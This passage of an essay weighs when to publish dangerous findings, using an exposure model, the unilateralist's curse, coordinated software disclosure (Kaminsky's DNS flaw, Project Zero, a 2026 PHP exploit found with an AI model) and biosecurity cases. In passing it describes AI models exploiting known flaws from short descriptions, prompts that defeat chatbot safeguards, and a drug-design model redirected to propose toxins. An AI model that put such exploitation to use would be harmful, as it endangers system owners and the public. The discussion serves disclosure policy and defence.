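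Exposure is the number of days when attackers can strike but defenders are not ready. If the claimant publishes, attackers are ready on day E and defenders on day D, so exposure is D − E. If the claimant withholds, attackers are ready on day R + E and defenders on day s + D, so exposure is s + D − R − E. A negative result counts as zero because defenders are ready before attackers.

| Illustration | D | E | R | s | Exposure if published | Exposure if withheld |
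|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix, slow rediscovery | 60 | 5 | 120 | 30 | 55 days | 0 days |
| Slow fix, quick rediscovery | 700 | 5 | 60 | 100 | 695 days | 735 days |
| Slow fix, with a safe partial proof | 700 | 5 | 60 | 20 | 695 days | 655 days |

With the quick fix, withholding prevents any exposure, because defenders start a month late but finish on day 90, and attackers are not ready until day 125. With the slow fix, withholding delays attackers by 60 days and defenders by 100, so it adds 40 days of exposure.

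When both exposures are above zero, subtracting one formula from the other cancels D and E and shows that withholding saves R − s days. Withholding therefore helps only if rediscovery takes longer than the delay that disbelief causes. In this model, a slower fix makes the danger worse but lengthens both exposures equally, so it is no argument for secrecy over publication, though people often defend secrecy by pointing out that a fix will take years.

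The third illustration is the same as the second, except that the claimant offers convincing evidence that does not reveal the method, such as a solved puzzle. Disbelief now adds 20 days instead of 100, and withholding becomes better than publishing. So a claimant with a good reason to keep the method secret also has a good reason to look for evidence that does not reveal it. Speeding up the fix would help even more, since cutting D from 700 to 500 days removes 200 days of exposure whether or not the claimant publishes.

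Two extreme cases favour publication. If attackers already have the method, R is zero and secrecy only adds the s days of disbelief. If defenders can finish before attackers could build anything, publication creates no exposure. Even if the method is withheld, the announcement can help attackers find it sooner. If it cut their search from 120 days to 70 in the first illustration, withholding would leave 15 days of exposure, still fewer than the 55 days from publication.

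Nobody knows R in advance. Suppose that in the second illustration attackers are equally likely to find the method in 20 days or in 300. Withholding then gives either 775 or 495 days of exposure, an average of 635, so it is the better choice. But half the time attackers find the method in 20 days and the claimant looks foolish for having kept it secret, so a bad outcome is weak evidence that the decision was wrong.

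The model leaves out several things that could change the decision. It counts days but not severity, and one day on which somebody could start an epidemic is worse than a year in which thieves could read some old emails. It also assumes that a secret stays secret until attackers rediscover it, but a method that hundreds of employees can read may leak. Attackers would then have the finished work while defenders still doubted that it existed. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals in weapons technology, because secrets may leak faster when the lead is larger.

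Defenders also don't all become convinced at the same time. A large company that the government has briefed may start work immediately, while a small one may never start. Fewer defenders will ignore a published attack, though some still will. Publication may also shorten D, because outside engineers can help with a fix only if they know what is broken.

The rule comparing R with s fails when a harm has no defence. There is no fix for disbelief to delay, so withholding the demonstration postpones the harm by R days with little downside. The case for secrecy is strongest here, and some biological claims come close to this situation. Even then, disbelief may do harm, because governments that doubt the danger may not restrict the equipment or materials an attacker would need.

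### When several people hold the secret

Often several people have the same result and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such a group will publish too often even if every member wants only the common good. This "unilateralist's curse" arises because each member makes a separate estimate of the value of publishing, and whoever has the highest estimate decides for everyone.

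In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. The probability that at least one person publishes is then

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1. Publishing is then clearly harmful, but a fairly ordinary error can make it look beneficial. The chance that at least one person publishes by mistake is 16% with one person, 29% with two, about 50% with four and 82% with ten.

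The chance depends heavily on how independent the errors are. Ten colleagues who have read the same internal memo will tend to make the same mistake, and if their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16%. The curse is more serious for rival laboratories in different countries, which have different information and may not know that anyone else has the result.

In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Four decades later, staff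 at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff believed the public needed the information to scrutinize nuclear policy.

The people who hold a result could compare their reasons before anyone acts, but they may not know who the others are, and describing the result to them may be the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote, deference to an institution that already has authority, or a stricter personal standard. Someone applying a stricter standard would ask whether publishing is still a good idea if they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, when two people can publish, each should do so only if their estimate of its value is above 0.54 instead of zero.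 With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

None of these remedies works in every case. A vote among AI companies would leave out the people whose systems are at risk. Deferring to national governments recreates the problem among governments, since the one that most favors publication can still act alone.

The same mathematics applies when any member of a group can block something useful. Suppose releasing some safe evidence has a value of +1 and needs approval from a company's lawyers, its security team, a partner company and a government agency. If each makes independent errors of the same size as before, there is about a 50% chance that at least one wrongly says no. A claimant who gives many people a veto to avoid reckless publication should expect to withhold too much.

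*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform and that progress has often depended on someone ignoring it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the hard case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They accept that the curse may have done more good than harm overall by offsetting excessive deference, but they suspect that people remember dissidents who turned out to be right more readily than those who did damage.

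The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, but says the dangers are already widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor part of them. That is less true when a private laboratory discovers an attack nobody else knows about. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* warns against treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in every group of agents, and people who take the curse into account can avoid much of the harm. The curse is a good reason to consult others before an irreversible publication, but no reason to believe the claim. Someone who doubts a claim can say so in public without revealing any method.

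### Secrecy and weak evidence

Another recommendation in the LessWrong essay is that people who oppose an action give "arguments about specific harms". Claimants who invoke an information hazard often give none, and skeptics reasonably suspect that people can use the phrase to hide a bad argument as well as a dangerous method.

A method is a data hazard only if it works, so someone who says "the evidence is too dangerous to show you" has assumed what they were asked to prove. If the method doesn't work, publishing it would give attackers little and would let everyone else stop taking unnecessary precautions.

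Estimates of the harm from publishing a method should also reflect how confident the claimant is that it works. If a working method would do 1,000 units of harm once published, and the chance that it works is 10%, the expected harm of publishing it is about 100 units. A claimant who calls the evidence preliminary cannot assume that the method is certain to work when arguing against its release.

Outside checks are rare in AI safety research even when secrecy doesn't prevent them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is too small for a precise figure, and only one person classified the papers, but the result gives no reason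 to assume that anyone else has checked a secret claim.

Navaie proposes that researchers who withhold material should have to do four things:

- list what they are withholding
- justify withholding it
- describe how they are reducing the risk and who can get access
- state a condition for reconsidering the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI did some of this in December. They said what they were withholding and suggested a reason, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They also said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and strengthened their models' safeguards. They did not say how an independent cryptographer could apply to see the evidence or what would lead them to publish it. They could have given a condition for publication, such as a date or a stage in the move to post-quantum encryption, without telling an attacker anything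 about the flaws.

Most claimants can also give rough answers to the five questions in public. They can say how long a fix should take, whether an attacker would need a laptop or a data centre, and why they expect rediscovery to take months or years. Outsiders can then dispute those estimates without seeing the method. If even a rough answer would reveal too much, the claimant can instead submit it to outside reviewers or to a committee that rules on information hazards.

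## What software security learned about publishing exploits

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about whether to publish working attacks. Most now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder first gives the evidence to those who can fix the flaw, then publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the software's vendor. From 1988 they could also tell CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), that vendors had no reason to hurry if nobody would hear of a flaw until it was fixed. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened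 researchers who wanted to disclose them.

Vendors could also say that a flaw existed only in theory. L0pht, a Boston hacker group, displayed on its website a remark attributed to Microsoft that dismissed a vulnerability as theoretical, and put its own slogan underneath, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

In the 1990s, frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw, often including exploit code, whether or not a fix exists. Their main outlet was Bugtraq, a public mailing list founded in 1993. A vendor could not call a flaw theoretical when thousands of readers had the code to exploit it. Administrators could run the code to check whether their own machines were vulnerable, but attackers could run it too.

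In 2001 a series of computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers for helping the people who wrote the worms (Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*). He wrote that every worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Culp objected to publishing exploit code, though not to announcing that a flaw existed, because administrators could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked.

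Schneier replied that the flaws existed whether or not anyone published them, and that the industry had already tried secrecy. The Code Red worm partly supports both men. Microsoft had released a patch about a month before the worm spread, so Culp was right that users did not need exploit code to protect themselves. But hundreds of thousands of machines were still unpatched, and withholding exploit code would not have fixed them.

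The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. It enforced the limit in January 2015, when it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer, and a month later Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose fix is nearly ready.

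### How a coordinated disclosure works now

Project Zero's rules are among the clearest, and many other finders use similar ones:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report, usually with a proof of concept, so that the vendor can reproduce the flaw.
2. Within about a week, Project Zero tells the public that it has reported something.
3. The vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, it has seven.
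4. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix, then publishes the details.
5. If the vendor misses it, Google Project Zero (2019) promises that the report "will become public at the deadline".

The vendor therefore gets the demonstration on the first day, and the public gets it up to four months later. The deadline seems to work. Project Zero reported that by mid-2019 vendors had fixed about 96% of the bugs it reported within the deadline, and that in 2021 they took 52 days on average to fix a bug, down from about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement.

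The early public notice in the second step began as a trial in July 2025. Willis (2025), announcing it for Project Zero, explained that one company's fix often has to pass through another company's product before it reaches users. A flaw in a chip driver, for example, remains open on users' phones until the phone maker ships the update. The notice gives companies further down the chain advance warning. It names only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) page listed a flaw in Apple's macOS, reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

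With each notice, Project Zero asks the public to believe in a flaw without evidence, as an AI laboratory does with a capability when it announces it and withholds the method. But a reader who doubts Project Zero knows when the details are due. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure the trial put on vendors but worried that people would panic over notices that give no hint of severity. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its competitors' products look unsafe.

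### Dan Kaminsky's warning

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky asked people across the internet to act on a claim he would not explain. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), he had found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numeric addresses of servers, while looking for a better way to stream video. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a fake site even when they had typed the right name.

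Many vendors' products had the flaw, so they had to fix it together. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped Kaminsky assemble them. Moussouris (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell* that when Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, whose organization made the most widely used DNS software, Vixie went quiet, then told him never to mention the flaw on an unencrypted line again. The vendors met at Microsoft in March and released their patches together on 8 July. They had written the patches so that a reader could not easily work out the flaw.

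Kaminsky told the public that the flaw was serious and that he would explain it at the Black Hat security conference in August. He wanted to pressure companies to update while keeping attackers "in the dark", as CircleID quoted him. He also asked other researchers not to speculate in public for that month.

Several experts thought Kaminsky was exaggerating. People had known about weaknesses in the same part of DNS for years, and he had a conference talk to promote. His most vocal critic was Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security. A DNS researcher whom Kaminsky had briefed disagreed, arguing that the world's vendors were unlikely to have all patched at once for no reason.

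Kaminsky settled the matter by explaining the flaw privately to Ptacek and another critic, Dino Dai Zovi. Both then said publicly that the danger was real, and Ptacek retracted his criticism on his blog. They were convincing because they understood DNS and had just been attacking the claim.

On 19 July Ptacek (2008), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, still objected to Kaminsky's "appeal to gag other researchers" who found the problem independently. Two days later Halvar Flake, a specialist in taking software apart, published a guess about the flaw. Somebody at Matasano then posted confirmation that Flake was right. The firm took the post down and Ptacek apologized, as eWeek reported, but copies had spread. Within days anybody could download working exploit code.

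The details had stayed private for 13 days after the patches, less than half the time Kaminsky wanted. In one group of DNS servers that was measured, 62% were vulnerable at the announcement. That share fell by about 10 points in the first week and then by about 8 points per week, so roughly 45% were still vulnerable when the details leaked. A month after the announcement, a quarter of the servers were still vulnerable and patching had nearly stopped.

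The obscure patches delayed experts only briefly. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, said that the first outsider to find the flaw needed about two days. That person kept quiet, so Kaminsky's embargo, the agreed period of silence, continued after the discovery.

Briefing Ptacek gave the public a reason to believe Kaminsky, but it also shared the secret with the firm that leaked it. A claimant who briefs critics has to accept some risk of a leak. Kaminsky limited the damage by briefing his critics only after the patches were available.

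### What the studies found

Economists and computer scientists have tested both sides of the argument over disclosure. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how likely vendors were to release a patch before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure multiplied the likelihood of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If that effect stayed constant over time, a vendor with an even chance of patching an undisclosed flaw within 70 days would have the same chance within about 28 days of disclosure. Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

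Vendors have a financial reason to respond. Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a software company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no patch was ready.

The effect on attackers is harder to measure, because nobody sees every attack. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but when it patched one that had not been public, they jumped and then gradually declined. A patch shows which code has changed, so it can lead attackers to the flaw even if the vendor explains nothing.

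Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked at records of files downloaded on 11 million real computers. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The starting volume was tiny, since attackers who have a secret flaw tend to save it for a few valuable targets, but the increase still shows how many attackers wait for someone else to do the research.

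These studies concern disclosure in general, while *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger in periods when many flaws appeared at once, which is worrying now that AI models find thousands of them.

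*Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2021) measured the link between published exploit code and attacks. It fitted a statistical model to about 25,000 flaws published from 2016 to 2018 to predict which ones attackers would use within a year. Attackers used 3.7% of them. The odds of attack were about 4.5 times higher for flaws with published exploit code, and about 7 times higher for flaws with an exploit built into a ready-made hacking toolkit. Some of this is surely not cause and effect, because flaws in popular software attract both researchers and attackers. The model adjusts for the vendor and the type of flaw, but this can't remove the problem.

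Culp was probably right, then, that published exploits make attacks happen sooner, and Schneier was right that vendors respond to publicity. The evidence supports telling the public that a flaw exists and holding back the exploit until people have had time to patch. No researcher has randomly assigned flaws to different disclosure policies, and most of the data come from before software routinely updated itself, so the figures are a rough guide to the present.

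### PHP2Shell

The same method faced a much harder test in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a server. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the maintainers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while fixing something else. The security team thought an attack might be possible in theory, but nobody found a way to carry one out. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the small team could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

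On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. On 11 August a Calif researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a working exploit. Within a day, fixing the flaw became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security, which a well-founded warning from PHP's own developer had not achieved in two years. This is good evidence for people who ask for demonstrations, although Calif had to show the exploit only to the maintainers.

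Maintainers also have reason to ask for a working example because AI has made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Since July, the PHP team has dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, compared with 15 flaws serious enough to publish.

Over the next ten weeks the circle of people who knew grew to include OpenAI, the security company Wiz, large web hosts, software distributors and several governments. The embargo held until two days before the planned release. Then it failed in several ways at once:

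- On 20 October the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reported that the person responsible had not known of any restriction.
- PHP's maintainers announced that a fix was coming and moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif posted a video of its proof of concept by mistake.
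- On the morning of 21 October Chainguard, a company that distributes secure software packages, shipped the fix to its customers more than six hours before the agreed time.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he had acted because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation said its team had found no working public exploit, and Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that the reports of attacks did not hold up. But Amazon's decoy systems had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before disclosure (Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*), so at least one attacker had apparently stolen the details or found the flaws independently. This makes Lorenc's fear more reasonable but does not settle whether he should have acted alone. His decision was a clear case of the unilateralist's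 curse. His customers gained six hours, but anyone who compared Chainguard's new package with the old one could start looking for the flaw six hours before everybody else had a fix.

The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites as a precaution. No wave of break-ins followed, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted. By 28 October, GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers across the internet, had counted 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws. Two succeeded, both from one address and both on GreyNoise's own deliberately vulnerable machines (GreyNoise, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

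Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives two explanations for the quiet week. The biggest hosts had received their patches early, and the flaws were difficult to exploit. We can't tell from the counts how much each contributed, and sites going offline may also have helped. So the quiet week is weak evidence that the warning was hype. We know the flaws are real because the maintainers confirmed them, the patches are public, and attackers have since made the exploit work.

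On 19 November, after the release, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up from the experience. Maintainers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, which is tested partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Organizations that protect many others then get a head start, followed by governments and then by more distributors and operators. Help continues after the release. Each participant receives only the information its job requires. A firewall company might need records of what an attack looks like on a network, while the people testing the patch need the working exploit. The plan also lists conditions for reconsidering the schedule, such as the flaw leaking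 or attackers starting to use it. OpenAI has not decided how long the secrecy should last and is asking maintainers for advice.

### From patch to attack

How long secrecy can last depends on how fast attackers work, and they were speeding up before AI could do much of the work. Google's security firm Mandiant tracks how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch appears. The average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, already described a conventional program that compared five Microsoft products before and after a patch and produced attacks on the unpatched versions within minutes.

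AI models have given that skill to people who lacked it. *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The model exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without. The sample is small and the model is now very old, but the gap shows how much a short description can help an attacker, even without exploit code. Newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview write exploits far better and may not need the description.

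The clearest example from October comes from Lorenc, who told a reporter that one of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, and that his team found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". By comparison, the first outsider to work out Kaminsky's flaw had a patch to study and took about two days.

Before AI, other people usually took much longer to find the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that somebody else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 secret exploits and put the figure at 5.7%. In the PHP case, three organizations reported the same underlying flaw within two weeks. All three were looking in the same place with similar tools, so the old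 rates may still hold for obscure software. For widely scanned software, a finder should now expect someone else to find the flaw within weeks at most, and within hours once news of it spreads.

Attackers still need time to build a working attack when a flaw is hard to exploit. They had the PHP patches, the public details and presumably AI models, yet five days passed before anyone confirmed a successful attack, and that was on a researcher's decoys (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Another 2026 flaw, wp2shell, was under active attack less than two days after it was patched, according to Searchlight Cyber, which found the flaw and sells early warnings. In either case, waiting 30 days after a patch to publish details protects far fewer people than it did in 2021, because many attackers now need only the patch.

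Faster attackers could justify either shorter deadlines or tighter secrecy. If others will soon find the flaw, a vendor that takes the full 90 days leaves its users exposed for most of that time. But maintainers can't always work faster. The PHP fix took 71 days of urgent work from the first report, and part of it still failed. The best remedy is probably to give maintainers more people and better tools.

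### Which AI claims resemble a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on three features of software. Somebody owns the program and can change it. A patch removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. Anyone with a spare computer can test an exploit in minutes without hurting anybody. How far these features apply varies widely between claims about AI.

| Claim | Who can fix it | What the fix is | How to test the claim |
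|---|---|---|---|
| A model found a flaw in a maintained program | The maintainers | A patch | Run the exploit on a spare machine |
| A prompt defeats a hosted chatbot's safeguards | The company that runs it | New filters or training, which may miss variants | Try the prompt, then check whether the answer is any good |
| A prompt defeats a downloadable model's safeguards | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | None that reaches those copies | The same |
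| A model can break into company networks by itself | Every company, separately | Better security everywhere, or limits on access to the model | Build a practice network |
| A model helps beginners make a pathogen | No single body | Vaccines and controls on materials, over months or years | Run a laboratory trial on something harmless |

The software rules work unchanged for claims like the first. The laboratory can give maintainers the exploit immediately and publish it after the patch. A claim that a model has found thousands of flaws combines many such claims, so the laboratory can prove it gradually as maintainers fix the flaws.

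Safeguards on a hosted chatbot are also fairly similar to software, but a new filter that blocks a particular prompt often leaves the underlying weakness in place. Publishing the blocked prompt can therefore help people find a new one that works.

The analogy fails for general capabilities. A 90-day deadline is useful because it pressures a vendor that could fix the problem but hasn't. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing the demonstration after 90 days would endanger the public, who have no patch to install. Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption fall in between, since replacements exist but take years to install.

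Capability claims also lack the independent finder who made disclosure deadlines credible. Project Zero could publish a Windows flaw over Microsoft's objections because it did not work for Microsoft. When a laboratory discovers that its own model is dangerous, it is both finder and owner, and nobody outside has the evidence or can set a deadline for publishing it. The laboratory can set its own date, as Anthropic did for its hidden flaw reports. Without such a date, the public has to wait for the owner to decide, as it did before Bugtraq.

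## What the life sciences learned about publishing dangerous results

Unlike most software flaws, dangerous results in biology seldom have an owner who can fix them before the details come out. This difference became obvious in late 2011, when the US government asked two groups of flu researchers to leave the methods out of experiments they were about to publish. The plan was to share the missing parts only with people who needed them, but it collapsed about four months later, largely because nobody could find a way to do that.

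### The H5N1 papers

The bird flu strain H5N1 began infecting people in 1997. Human infections are rare, but by February 2013 the virus had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed cases. Nearly all of them had caught it from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could spread easily from person to person. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, paid several groups to find out. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

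Each group had a full proof of concept in ferrets, but neither had shown that its virus would spread between people, or how many it would kill if it did.

In September 2011, Fouchier described his results in ominous terms at a conference in Malta. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts in biology, medicine, security and law, to review both manuscripts. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the first members received the papers by courier in October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The board had never recommended withholding anything, and in 2005 it had approved full publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later had some regrets about that decision.

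On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the general finding but leave out the methods and detailed data, which only approved scientists and health officials would see. Its members explained their reasons in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. But they unanimously judged that the details could help someone build such a virus, and that this danger outweighed the benefits of publishing them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction but decided that the work was too easy to repeat to publish in full. Another member, Michael Osterholm, repeatedly pointed out that nobody could take the papers back once they were published.

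The board's plan would have met two of skeptics' three demands. The public would have learned that the result existed, and approved scientists could have checked it. But only people with access to the full papers could have repeated it.

### Why nobody could share the missing parts

The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, accepted the advice and passed it to the journals, but could not enforce it. The journals agreed in principle, on condition that the government set up a way to give the full papers to people who needed them (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). Officials said they were working on one, but several problems prevented them from succeeding.

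Governments restrict the export of information that could help someone make weapons, but they normally exempt basic research. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the exemption holds only while scientists share their results freely. When the two groups agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption. Their work then fell under laws meant for weapons technology, and they could no longer discuss it freely with colleagues abroad. The board's international experts could read the revised papers only after officials had obtained export licences, and they had to hand back their copies.

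Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed to share samples of flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, such as Indonesia, could take redaction to mean that the United States was keeping the benefits to itself.

Somebody also had to decide who qualified for access, and then run the system. Ken Berns, a board member, recalled in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

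In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They concluded that redaction was not workable in the time available. Some added that it would hide little, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. Most of the participants were flu researchers, who had their own reasons to favour open publication, but the practical objections to redaction were sound.

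### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Officials told the members that a system for selective sharing was impossible, so they had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments for and against publication. The majority thought that neither paper gave enough information to make a virus that was highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that secrecy would damage cooperation with the countries where the virus was circulating. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would soon enable misuse. They also doubted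 that the data would help much, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

The 18 voters had all read the full manuscripts, received a classified briefing and questioned Fouchier, reportedly for two hours. They still disagreed about whether his virus was as deadly as the wild one. Fouchier and Kawaoka had explained in Geneva that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood before. Even so, Keim said the 12 who voted to publish remained uneasy. Seeing all the evidence did not settle the argument even among experts, though people who demand to see it often assume that it will.

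The board cited new information as the reason for its reversal. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, said another big reason was that selective sharing had become impossible, and Berns agreed. Keim and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access. Osterholm complained in a leaked letter that the presentations had been one-sided. The NIH official in charge of the board denied this. Critics pointed out that NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board and paid for many of its members' research. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience.

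*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier could not send his revised paper to *Science* until the Dutch government lifted its export restrictions, and *Science* published it in June. The 60-day pause in this kind of work that flu researchers had announced in January lasted a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, *Nature*'s editors decided that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting a paper to selected readers.

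No known attack has drawn on either paper. This is only weak evidence that the dissenters were wrong, because biological attacks are rare and few people could repeat the work.

The government made a lasting change to how it handled research before anyone wrote it up. David Relman, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had been debating the issue "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". During the March meeting, the government released a policy requiring its agencies to look for seven types of risky experiment in the research they funded. NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and found ten of concern, seven of them on flu.

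### Toxic molecules

Researchers have since handled dangerous results in other ways, and three recent cases involve either AI or a technology that does not exist yet.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI model they used to design medicines could also design poisons. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and the model predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The team made none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, explains that the team published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail.

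The public therefore got a description of the result but not the molecules. Outsiders had only the team's word for the rest, except for anything the journal's editors and referees saw. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the search was working, because chemists already know that those molecules are lethal. The only evidence that the new molecules were lethal was the model's prediction.

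The review concludes that the team showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model, but not that the new molecules were toxic. That should satisfy a skeptic who doubted that such a model could be misused, but not one who doubts that it makes a chemical attack more likely. An attacker can already read about known weapons, and would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the poison safely. Publishing the list of molecules would not have helped settle that doubt, since nobody could responsibly make them to test them.

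### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an engineered microbe built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognize it and that few predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

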